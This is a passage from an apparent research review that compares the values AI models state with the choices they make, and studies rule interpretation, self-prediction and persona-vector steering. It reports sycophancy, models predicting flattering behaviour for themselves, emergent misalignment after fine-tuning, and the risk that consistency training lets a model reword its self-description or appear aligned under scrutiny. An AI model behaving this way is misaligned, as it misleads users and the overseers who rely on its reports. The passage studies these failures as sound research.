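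Raters also prioritized some principles over others, and training did not reliably pass this order on to models. Rejecting conspiracy theories was near the top of the order for the human raters in Anthropic's harmlessness data, and being helpful was near the bottom. A reward model trained on their choices ordered 14.3% of the possible pairs of principles differently from them. A Llama-3 chat model trained with such a reward model ordered 71.2% of the pairs differently, no better than before the training (69.0%). However, the chat model also chose against the principles in about two thirds of the cases where the principles agreed. It may have been poor at comparing two responses, in which case its choices are weak evidence of its priorities.

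A dataset of fixed response pairs can't show everything a rule leaves open. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* points out that a model writing its own answer might ask a clarifying question, refuse, or offer part of what the user wants, and the pairs may include none of these options.

### Rewriting a rule or fixing how to read it

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses two methods from law to try to reduce discretion. One is to rewrite unclear rules, as legislators and agencies can, and the other is to adopt conventions for reading them, as courts can.

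They took 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and had five open models judge whether responses in ordinary chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one on recognising a right to equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations, probably because most conversations have nothing to do with either subject. If a model fixes a spreadsheet, for example, a literal judge may find that it failed to "clearly recognize" equality, while another may see nothing wrong.

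To fix the reading, He and colleagues told all five judges to use the same strategy. One strategy was to read the rule narrowly, by its exact words, and another was to read it broadly, by its purpose. Ten more came from traditional legal conventions. They measured disagreement by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*p* is the share of judges who give a particular verdict. With two possible verdicts, the entropy *H* is 0 if all the judges agree and 1 if they split evenly. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, judges with no set strategy had the highest or nearly the highest entropy. Many strategies helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about benefiting humanity. Without a set strategy, the models usually read rules broadly.

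For the rewriting experiment, a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged each conversation under all twelve strategies. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers looked for ones on which the twelve readings agreed. These are the selected results for five other rules, shortened here, on 5,000 conversations that played no part in the rewriting:

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
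|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
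| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

An entropy of 0.41 is what one dissenting reading out of twelve would produce in every conversation. After rewriting, the readings almost never differed.

Most of seven human annotators found no substantial change of meaning in these revisions, but the first one does seem to change what the rule requires. A recipe for soup does not oppose torture, so under a strict reading it breaks the original rule. It plainly doesn't condone torture either, so it satisfies the new one. The rewrite produces agreement by turning a duty to speak against something into a ban on supporting it. (The paper's discussion describes this change the other way round, but its list of rules has it in this order.)

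Low entropy also doesn't show that the verdicts are right. If every reading found that every response broke a rule, the entropy would be zero. He and colleagues accept that their method doesn't ensure that a rewritten rule matches its author's intention, and that authors sometimes leave rules vague on purpose to cover unforeseen cases. The twelve readings all came from one model, so they don't show whether the new wordings bring different models into agreement.

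### Values cards

The Meaning Alignment Institute argues that adding and refining rules is the wrong remedy because rules fail in situations their writers didn't foresee. It notes that an oversight board has had Meta's content rules revised about 200 times in four years. The institute instead proposes "model integrity", which means that a model acts consistently on clear values that people can inspect. For example, an agent looking for a festival site could follow rules about price and size. But if it and the landowner's agent each understood what the other side cared about, they might agree to spend some of the proceeds on restoring the land.

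Single words are also inadequate for this purpose. The Institute's main example is "helpful", which could mean caring about how a user's life goes or keeping her in the conversation as long as possible. A company under commercial pressure could drift from the first meaning to the second without changing the word. The Institute's evidence that this is already happening is weak, consisting of user complaints, a few informal tests and Claude's own answers about its values. The criticism also predates Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which relies much less on single words.

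In place of a word, the Institute writes a "values card". A card describes a situation and what someone acting on the value pays attention to in it. An invented card for one kind of helpfulness, in which a user faces a hard decision, might list:

- facts about her situation that she hasn't considered yet
- moments when she talks about what she wants, as opposed to what others expect
- choices that she could reverse later
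- signs that she is becoming able to decide without the assistant

Unlike the word "helpful", the last line rules out an assistant that encourages her to come back every evening. Each line must also describe something that a person who holds the value cares about for its own sake. "Whether she gives the conversation five stars" would fail this test because it matters only as a means to something else.

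The Institute trained a small model, WiseLLaMa-8B, on answers written with such considerations in mind. The model marks passages of its answers with the value that supposedly guided them, and users can open that value's card. In a test with 78 crowdworkers, the Institute found signs that people could understand the model's values, liked them and could use them to predict its behaviour, but it calls the results inconclusive. The marks are weak evidence that the values guided the answers, because a model can learn to attach a suitable value to a passage it would have written anyway.

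A more basic objection is that the promised structure is unclear. The Institute wants values to be "well-structured", but none of its three criteria for integrity concerns how values fit together. The criteria are that people can understand the values, that the model acts on them reliably, and that people can tell where to trust it. A card structures a single value but doesn't settle what happens when two cards apply. For the letter from the dead father, one card might favour comforting the user and another might favour healthy boundaries in grief. The Institute refers to its earlier work on "moral graphs" for relations between values, but its open questions include how values can be reconciled and which can be held together, and the twelve models disagreed on those two questions.

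One reader of the proposal raised a different concern, that users may want a model to be a principled partner, but its developer may still need it to accept correction, even against its values.

### What OpenAI uses its specification for

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the specification as a text mainly for people to read, whereas the Institute describes it as a rulebook for compliance. Because the text is public, users can tell whether an odd answer is a mistake or intended, and critics can object to specific statements. Inside the company, it gives research, legal and product teams the same rules to discuss and provides a list of behaviours to test. OpenAI calls it "an interface, not an implementation", because it describes how models should behave and leaves out most of how the company trains them.

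OpenAI agrees with the Institute that a phrase like "be helpful and safe" is not enough, but its reason is different. OpenAI argues that people disagree about what the phrase requires, and that greater intelligence won't settle this. A model given only that instruction would decide for itself which content to refuse, and the public would have no written boundary to debate. The Institute wants a model to reason from good values in new situations. OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue goals on their own judgement, even the goal of benefiting humanity, because the company would then be deciding moral questions for everyone who uses them.

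The specification resolves conflicts through a "chain of command". Each rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the higher level prevails. Some safety rules hold whatever the user or developer wants. Other rules are defaults, so a user can override the rule against abuse by asking for a rude joke about herself. For unclear cases, the specification adds lists of considerations and short examples of good and bad answers.

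This ranking settles many conflicts between instructions. It is less useful when two rules have the same authority, or when it is unclear whether a safety rule covers the request, as in Zhang and colleagues' example of information that could help research or cause harm. OpenAI compares the document to a written constitution, which also needs rulings on particular cases. It says it revises the text partly because some passages have several reasonable readings.

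OpenAI also gives reasons besides ambiguity why its models depart from the specification, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current models. Training can't cover every situation, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can produce the right answers for reasons that fail in other situations. OpenAI notes that judging older models by newer rules had a small effect in its own tests. This may also have raised the failure rates in the stress test, since one of the five models tested, GPT-4o, was first released eleven months before the April 2025 specification.

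## Stated values compared with chosen actions

A model's behaviour can differ from its own description of its values as well as from its developer's. A chatbot asked whether it values honesty will almost certainly answer yes, but the answer is useful only if it helps predict what the chatbot writes when a lie would please the user. A model's stated values are those it describes when asked, and its enacted values are those its choices in concrete situations favour.

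### Social power and health in Nigeria

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) describes ValueActionLens, a test that asks a model two questions about the same value, country and topic. One asks how far the model agrees with a value, such as social power, in the context of health in Nigeria. The other asks it to choose between an action that expresses the value and one that rejects it. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with social power but chose the action that expressed it. In one example from the dataset of an action expressing social power, the speaker decides which healthcare provider the family will visit and makes sure that everyone complies.

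The full test combines 12 countries, 11 topics and 56 narrower values from Schwartz's theory. That makes 7,392 cases, and a language model wrote both actions for each. Shen and colleagues put every question in eight wordings, averaged the answers and measured the gap in three ways:

- The alignment rate reduces each answer to "agree" or "disagree" and calculates an F1 score for the "disagree" answers.
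- The alignment distance keeps the strength of the answers. It is |*v* − *a*|, where *v* is the stated score and *a* is the score from the chosen actions.
- The alignment ranking sorts the 56 values by distance within a country or topic, with the largest gaps first.

The table shows the alignment rate, averaged over the 12 countries, and the cases in which a model's two answers conflicted. (The paper's text mentions six models, but its tables list seven.)

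| Model | Alignment rate | Agrees with the value, picks the rejecting action | Disagrees with the value, picks the expressing action | Conflicts, share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 415 | 729 | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 0.51 | 789 | 413 | 16.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 626 | 427 | 14.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.46 | 497 | 695 | 16.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.44 | 802 | 284 | 14.7% |
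| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.41 | 903 | 203 | 15.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.18 | 36 | 1,385 | 19.2% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of 0.18 sounds as if the model nearly always contradicted itself, but its two answers matched in 81% of cases. The rate is

rate = 2*b* / (2*b* + *m*)

where *b* is the number of cases in which the model disagrees with a value and also picks the action that rejects it, and *m* is the number of conflicts. Cases in which the model agrees with a value and acts on it make up the majority, and the formula ignores them. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly ever picked the rejecting action, so its *b* was tiny. A program that always picked the expressing action would have matched the model's stated answers almost as often and scored zero.

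The direction of the conflict also differs between models. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly endorsed a value and then picked the action that rejected it, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did the reverse. Several models also did worse on African and Asian countries. Llama's rate, for example, was 0.51 for the United States and 0.30 for Uganda. With GPT-4o-mini, "choosing own goals" had the largest gap of all 56 values for the Philippines but a small one for the United States.

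Errors in the test materials could account for some of the conflicts. Annotators from the countries concerned checked 90 of the actions and judged 88% of them correct, so the error rate was about 12%, not far below the rate of conflicts. It is also unclear how much the conflicts matter in practice. One of the researchers read about 7,100 conflicting answers and marked 480 as possible risks, mostly of discrimination.

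### Ten models and 47 people

People don't always act on their stated values either, so a gap in a model means little without a human figure beside it. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) criticises ValueActionLens for leaving this out. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, supply one. (This is not the Huang of *Values in the Wild*.)

The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, on subjects from careers to marriage. For each request, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 each wrote ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's values. The researchers split the 20 actions into five questions with four options each, which made 15,000 questions in total. Ten models and 55 Americans took part, and 47 of the Americans passed the attention checks. All participants also filled in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire.

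Each respondent has ten declared scores from the questionnaire and ten enacted scores, each of which is the share of choices that went to one value. Across the ten values, the correlation between declared and enacted scores was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. Squaring these correlations shows that the questionnaire accounts for about 10% of the variation in the models' choices and 17% in the people's.

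Both correlations are weak, but the figures are too imprecise to show that people are more consistent than models. With only ten values to correlate, a conventional 95% confidence interval around 0.41 runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. The figures also compare group averages, so they don't show how well one person's questionnaire predicts that person's own choices.

The models' enacted scores correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 between every two models, American or Chinese, while correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Huang and colleagues conclude that alignment training has given the models one homogeneous set of values. But the average person's choices also correlated at 0.99 with the average model's, which suggests the simpler explanation that some of the options are better advice. In the paper's example, a woman's former partner plans to introduce their three-year-old son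 to his new girlfriend without discussing it with her first, even though the parents had agreed to do so. One option is to propose a meeting about the agreement, and another is to use her position as a parent to insist on being consulted. Many people would suggest the meeting whatever their values.

The contrast with people is probably exaggerated too. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions in five wordings, whereas each person answered about 107. Huang and colleagues chose that number to keep the error in a value's share within 15 percentage points, which is a large error for this purpose. When a question was repeated, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Models with similar averages can also answer individual questions differently, as the twelve models did when they disagreed over conflicts in the stress test of specifications.

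### Recognising a value and holding it

Huang and colleagues also asked four of the models to choose the option that best matched a named value, and the models were right 88.7% of the time. When they told the models to impersonate someone who strongly holds that value, accuracy fell. Gemini-2.5-Pro had the largest drop, 3.9% on average and 6.6% for Achievement. On questions where a model had already recognised the right option, the drop reached 10%.

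Calling this drop "role-play resistance" claims too much. The count includes only questions a model got right the first time, so any randomness in its answers guarantees a lower score on a second attempt. The instructions also set different tasks. An ambitious person can still choose to rest when ill, so an option that expresses another value may be a good impersonation. The drop is notably small. A value assigned in the prompt predicts a model's choices far better than the values the model declares on a questionnaire.

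### Room for a neutral answer

The size of a gap depends heavily on which answers the experimenter allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested 24 models on 16 values drawn from the published principles of Anthropic and OpenAI. To get the stated values, they asked which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should generally take priority. To get the enacted ones, they used 3,000 dilemmas in which the model plays, for example, an AI system monitoring a clinical trial and chooses between two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind the chosen action and a loss for the values behind the other. The wins and losses gave a second ranking, which they compared with the stated one by Spearman's rank correlation:

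ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks, and *n* is 16.

When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in both tasks, the rank correlation (ρ) between its stated values and the values shown in its chosen actions was about 0.2. When it could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the questions about stated values, ρ rose to about 0.7 on the same dilemmas, and the typical distance between a value's two ranks fell from almost six places to less than four. Agreement also improved for most other models, because the stated ranking now left out pairs on which a model had no firm preference.

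Mahajan and colleagues then allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas as well, and ρ dropped to around zero or below for many models. Some models declined to choose so often that few decisions remained to rank. The apparent effect of capability also depended on where neutral answers were allowed. When they were allowed only for stated values, more capable models had smaller gaps between stated values and choices (a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). When both tasks forced a choice, capability had no clear relation to the gap.

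None of these figures is the true gap. Dropping neutral answers makes sense if they mean that a model has no preference, but "it depends" can also be a considered position. A nurse who says "it depends" about privacy and safety may well have firm rules for particular patients that a ranking of abstract words can't express.

The wording of a questionnaire also affects the results. In Huang and colleagues' study, scores varied by 9.3% across five versions of the instructions and by 2.5% across versions of the dilemmas. One version of the instructions asked the model how it generally responds to prompts, and another asked for its "personal feelings or subjective experiences". *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites an earlier study by Rozen and colleagues in which the apparent consistency of a model's values depended strongly on how the researchers asked about them.

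Finally, Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, with instructions to follow it in strict order. This seldom brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and Claude models' choices moved further from it. The way the enacted ranking is measured may partly explain these results. If care and protection usually favour the same action, a model that acts on protection will usually be counted as choosing care too, however low care is on its list. So even a model that followed its instructions perfectly could have an enacted ranking that differs from its stated one.

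### Asking about the same situation

A model can value security in general and still have good reason to advise a particular user to take a risk. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) therefore measured stated values separately for each of 4,941 requests for advice. They prompted GPT-4o to state whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values, and then to write the advice. Two judge models labelled the values in that advice. The study repeated this procedure with three other models on a tenth of the requests.

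The F1 score for the match between stated and written values was 0.44 to 0.48, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Asking for four steps of reasoning before the reply lowered the score by about 0.04 in three of the four models and raised it by 0.02 in Gemini-3-Flash. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned Stimulation, Power or Achievement, but its reply left them out. Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", though real deliberation can also involve considering a value and setting it aside.

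The scoring penalizes short replies. If a model says its advice should encourage six values and the reply touches on only two, the other four count as neutral and therefore as mismatches. Rakshit and colleagues got larger improvements from rewriting the finished reply than from correcting the reasoning, but the study's own judge guided the rewriting, so this comparison is partly circular.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour directly. They used nine evaluations, one of which measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, subject by subject. They then correlated predicted rates with measured ones:

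| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself, with the choice framed as a conflict between its values | 0.09 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.28 |
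| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to reflect some information about AI assistants in general but hardly any about the models themselves. Asking models about themselves mainly made their answers more flattering. When asked from a description, they predicted rates of harmful behaviour 0.15 lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Newer and larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than small models did.

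In Huang and colleagues' study, all ten models made nearly the same choices on average, so one model's questionnaire answers would predict another model's choices about as well as they would predict its own. Even a strong correlation between answers and choices would not have shown that a model's stated values describe that model in particular.

### What a gap can mean

A gap between the values a model states in a questionnaire and the actions it chooses may mean that the stated values don't guide its actions. The model may also have had no firm position for the questionnaire to measure, or it may be acting on the stated value together with others that the scenario brings in.

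Other values clearly play a part in some of the examples. In one case from ValueActionLens, a model endorses loyalty in a religious group and then picks the action of publicly criticising members with whom it disagrees. The dataset's own explanation is that the action puts "personal principles or other values" before loyalty. The Nigerian example is similar, because someone who takes charge of a family's healthcare may care about the family's health. A simple model of such a choice adds up all the values involved:

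log-odds of choosing A over B = Σ *w*ₖ(*A*ₖ − *B*ₖ)

Here *w*ₖ is how strongly the model values *k*, and *A*ₖ and *B*ₖ are how strongly the two actions express it. Suppose a model gives social power a weight of −1 and family health a weight of 2. Taking charge scores 1 on both values, and letting everyone decide scores 0 on power and 0.3 on health. The sum is −1 + 1.4 = 0.4, so the model takes charge about 60% of the time. ValueActionLens would record a gap between the model's stated values and its actions, even though the model is acting on the weights it stated.

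The rise in Llama's correlation from 0.2 to 0.7 supports the view that forced questions produce positions a model doesn't firmly hold. The evidence that models act against values they do hold is weaker. Rakshit and colleagues provide the best evidence of this because they compare stated values with advice on the same request, but their scoring could produce much of the gap. Blandfort and Pawar's models were given the exact questions and could take every value in them into account, yet they still predicted their own choices poorly. That is a failure of self-knowledge, which doesn't show that the models ignored values they knew they had. Together, the studies support only the conclusion that stated values are weak predictors of choices, and the experiments have not separated the possible reasons.

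To separate them, an experimenter could first ask about each value in many wordings, with neutral answers allowed, and keep only the positions that hold up. Raters would then score both actions on every value, and the experimenter would write two versions of each scenario. In one version of the Nigerian case, everyone in the family will see a good doctor either way, and the actions differ only in who decides. In the other, a sick relative will go untreated unless someone takes charge. The explanations predict different results:

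| Explanation of the gap | Only stable positions kept | Rival values also removed |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not act on what it says | Gap remains | Gap remains |
| The questionnaire measures little | Few positions survive, and the gap shrinks | Little further change |
| The scenario calls on other values | Gap remains | Gap disappears, and returns in the version with the sick relative |

The design also needs repeated choices, to show how much of the gap is random, and a group of people who take the same test. Predicting the model's choices from another model's stated values would show whether its own stated values describe it specifically. Each of these studies has some of these parts, but none has all of them.

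### Training a model to match its own description

If a model's description of itself is inaccurate, a developer could train the two to agree. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose this as one case of a general method. Ordinary training scores one answer at a time. They would add a score φ for how well several answers fit together, and maximise

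*L*(θ) + λ · E[φ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters, *L* is the ordinary training objective, E is the average over sampled answers and λ sets how much consistency counts. For values, φ would measure whether a trait that the model declares describes what it does in a concrete task. The same framework covers models that explain their own activations.

φ scores how well a model's stated values match its actions, so training can raise it by changing either one. For example, a model might say "I don't flatter users" but praise 30 out of 100 weak essays. It could raise its score by no longer praising them. It could also change its description to "I praise about a third of weak essays", which is accurate but doesn't help the writers, or to "I try to balance encouragement with candour", which fits almost any behaviour and so predicts nothing. A developer can't distinguish these outcomes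 from the consistency score alone, and a model can probably learn new words more easily than new behaviour across thousands of situations.

Pres and colleagues distinguish training that corrects a model's description of itself from training that corrects its behaviour. One of their procedures holds either the description or the behaviour fixed while updating the other, so a developer could keep the declared trait and train only the behaviour. They also warn that a model might avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious, and recommend combining φ with rewards for helpful and specific answers. They accept that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, because a model might learn a coherent way of appearing aligned under scrutiny. Still, they expect models that describe themselves reliably to be easier to oversee. They argue for a research programme and don't test the method on declared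 values.

Experiments suggest that training can create a mismatch between what a model says and what it does. The ship dispatcher trained by Baines and colleagues kept endorsing a charter it had largely stopped following. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the recorded behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their new descriptions partly matched how they had behaved before it. They did not get better at predicting other kinds of behaviour.

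Fine-tuning can change how a model acts. In an experiment from *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, a model almost always attacked the target it had rated most likely to be defended, and fine-tuning it on a small sample of people's answers more than halved how often it did so. But making a model more consistent does not always make it behave better. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied consistency training to models deliberately given bad habits. The training reduced some of these habits, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, but strengthened sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, which is already consistent in its way. Africa and Mani recommend removing sycophancy before such training and searching for harmful behaviour again afterwards.

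## From a written trait description to a direction in the activations

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to measure and change a trait such as sycophancy through a model's activations. This helps developers because they can't rely on a model's own account of how often it flatters people. The method needs only the trait's name and a description in ordinary language. It produces a persona vector, which is a difference in means like the value vectors of Han and colleagues. A language model writes all the material for it, while Han and colleagues began with real user queries.

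### From a description to a steered answer

A language model starts with a description of the trait, such as "flatters users and agrees with their opinions even when they are wrong" (this wording and the examples that follow are invented). It writes five instructions that ask for the trait, such as "Agree with whatever the user believes", and five that ask for the opposite, such as "Give your honest opinion, even if it is unwelcome". It also writes a scoring guide for an LLM judge and 40 questions that could bring out the trait. One might be, "I've quit my job to write poetry. Great idea, isn't it?"

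Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) reran the pipeline in *Steer Like the LLM*. They used half of the questions to build the vector and half to test it. They put each of the ten instructions before each of the 20 questions used to build the vector, and the model answered every combination ten times. This gave 1,000 answers written under instructions to flatter and 1,000 written under instructions not to. A judge removed answers that were incoherent or did not follow their instruction, and the vector is the difference in means between the two remaining sets.

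To steer the model, an experimenter leaves out the instructions and adds the vector to the activations while the model answers a test question. The model may then tell the new poet that her decision is brave and inspired. Anthropic tried this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The sycophancy vector made answers more flattering, the hallucination vector made the models invent information, and the "evil" vector led them to discuss unethical acts. So a written description can produce a direction that changes behaviour as described, although a direction built from answers to explicit requests may differ from one built from unprompted behaviour.

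The pipeline also requires the model to write the examples it is asked for. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not use it to build an "evil" vector for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write them.

### How far a vector moves a trait

Zeng and colleagues built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. They raised the steering strength from 0 to 2.5 and had gpt-oss-20b score the answers from 0 to 100. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than ten points.

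| Kind of trait | Traits | Average gain, Qwen3-8B | Average gain, gpt-oss-20b | Natural traits, Qwen3-8B | Natural traits, gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's manner (such as empathy) | 17 | 18.4 | 11.6 | 6 | 6 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 21.4 | 11.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 6 | 7 |
| Work as an agent (such as collaboration) | 9 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 9 | 9 |

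Hyperbole, hallucination and sycophancy rose most, while the traits of a good agent, which include being ethical, hardly changed. Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly on departures from a model's defaults, but a trait that already scores 90 out of 100 can't rise by more than ten points. Since the experiment only pushed traits upward, it doesn't show whether a vector could make a model less ethical or less collaborative. The averages cover every layer tested, so a vector applied at its best layer would have a larger effect than the table shows.

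A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable. Six of those were natural defaults in both models, and none of the ten undesirable traits were. The undesirable traits, such as premature reassurance, were mostly easy to steer towards, so the pipeline can produce them as well as suppress them.

Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen3-8B towards two general traits at once, testing all 171 pairs. When neither trait was a default, adding both vectors sometimes lowered both scores by more than 20 points compared with steering towards each trait alone. This never happened when one of the two was a default.

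### Reading a trait before the answer

A persona vector can also measure a trait without changing it. The measurement is the projection of an activation *a* onto the vector *v*, which is how far *a* extends in that direction:

projection = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|

Anthropic wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, combined them with different questions, and measured the projection before the model began its answer. When the projection was high, the answer tended to show the trait. In principle, a developer could use a high projection as a warning, for example when a long conversation has pushed a model towards flattery.

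The test is easier than that use, however, because a system prompt that asks for flattery makes flattery likely, and anyone who read the prompt could make the same prediction. The vector comes from the contrast between such prompts, so a high projection may only show that the prompt asks for flattery. A harder test would keep the prompt fixed, or use conversations in which nobody mentions flattery, and check whether the projection still distinguishes flattering answers from candid ones.

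### Screening and correcting training

Fine-tuning can change a model's traits unintentionally. Models trained on one of Anthropic's datasets, which contained only wrong answers to maths problems, became more sycophantic, hallucinated more and gave more "evil" answers. This is a case of emergent misalignment. Across the fine-tuned models, changes in a trait correlated strongly with shifts in the activations along that trait's vector. The researchers had designed many of these datasets to produce large changes, so the correlation doesn't show that the vectors would detect small changes.

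Anthropic compared two remedies. Subtracting the vector from the finished model's activations reversed the unwanted change but could lower the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The other remedy adds the vector during training. Training on flattering answers normally changes the model's weights until the model flatters too. When the added vector already produces the flattery, training changes the weights less, so removing the vector afterward removes most of the flattery. In Anthropic's experiments, this method lowered MMLU scores little or not at all.

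The same vector can screen data before training starts. For each training example, the experimenter compares the answer in the data with the answer the model would have written itself:

projection difference = projection of the training answer − projection of the model's own answer

Suppose *v* = (3, 1), as in the earlier example, and the average activation is (4, 2) for the training answer and (1, 1) for the model's own answer. Their projections onto *v* are 4.43 and 1.26, so this example would pull the model about 3.2 units towards the trait.

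Anthropic applied this measure to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Models trained on the examples with the highest differences for a trait showed more of it than models trained on random examples, and those trained on the lowest typically showed less. The pattern held after an LLM judge removed every example that openly displayed the trait. Some of the remaining examples were not obviously suspicious, such as requests for romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination.

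A judge working from the written description passed examples that later made a model more sycophantic, while the vector identified them. This is the best evidence that a vector can do something its description can't. But a judge asked a different question, such as whether training on this answer would encourage flattery, might have caught more of these examples.

### The vector and the prompt it came from

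Besides detecting a trait, a vector can change a model's answers, but a developer could also do that by putting the description in the prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the two methods on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. An LLM judge scored each answer for the trait and for coherence. They compared the methods at the same level of coherence because a strong enough vector can produce a high trait score in nearly meaningless text.

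| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Persona vector, as coherent as the prompt | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Persona vector, coherence of 80 out of 100 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| A-PSR, as coherent as the prompt | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

The persona vector did much worse than the kind of prompts used to generate its examples, partly because it adds the same amount to every token's activations. Heyman and Vandeputte compared activations with and without a prompt asking for sycophancy, and found that the prompt changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all.

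Their own method, A-PSR, imitates this pattern. At each layer, it changes the activation *a* to

*a*\* = *a* + α · max(0, *w* · *a* + *b*) · *z*

Training adjusts the direction *z*, the weights *w* and the number *b* until the activations resemble those the prompt would have produced. If *w* · *a* + *b* is −0.4 for one token and 1.2 for the next, the first token's activation stays the same and the second's moves by 1.2α*z*. A-PSR scored higher than the prompt on all three models, but it learns only from cases in which the prompt succeeded, so someone still has to write a prompt that works.

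For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, A-PSR produced activations from the tenth layer onward that were closer to the original prompt's than those produced by a differently worded prompt for the same trait. Two descriptions that mean the same to a reader can therefore affect a model's activations quite differently, even if both make the model flatter the user.

Developers can also use a prompt and a vector together. Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding a single-layer version of their method to the prompt raised accuracy on formatting instructions from 72.5% to 89.8% for Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% for Gemma-2-9B.

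### Five hundred concepts, few of them values

A comparison on three traits could depend on which traits were chosen. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts in each of four tests, two on Gemma-2-2B and two on Gemma-2-9B. Each concept is a short description taken from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 texts containing each concept, and the activation methods learned from these texts and 72 ordinary answers. For the prompting method, a language model turned each concept into an instruction for the tested model.

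Each method then had to work the concept into answers to everyday requests. A judge gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (*c*), relevance to the request (*r*) and fluency (*f*), and the harmonic mean combined them:

score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*r* + 1/*f*), or 0 if any of the three is 0

Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and the user wants a pasta recipe. A fluent essay about the bridge with no recipe gets 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency. Its overall score is 0, although the ordinary average is 1.33. If the answer includes a rough recipe and relevance rises to 1, the overall score is 1.5.

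The table gives average steering scores. It also shows how well the methods detected a concept in text, measured by the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it (guessing would give 0.5).

| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
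| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

At the time, no activation method steered as well as prompting on average. Prompting's score also rose the most with model size, from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the difference in means stayed at about 0.24. For detection, the order was nearly reversed, and the difference in means scored slightly higher than prompting. The linear probe was almost as good at detection but among the worst at steering. The direction (1, −1) in the first section illustrated this problem.

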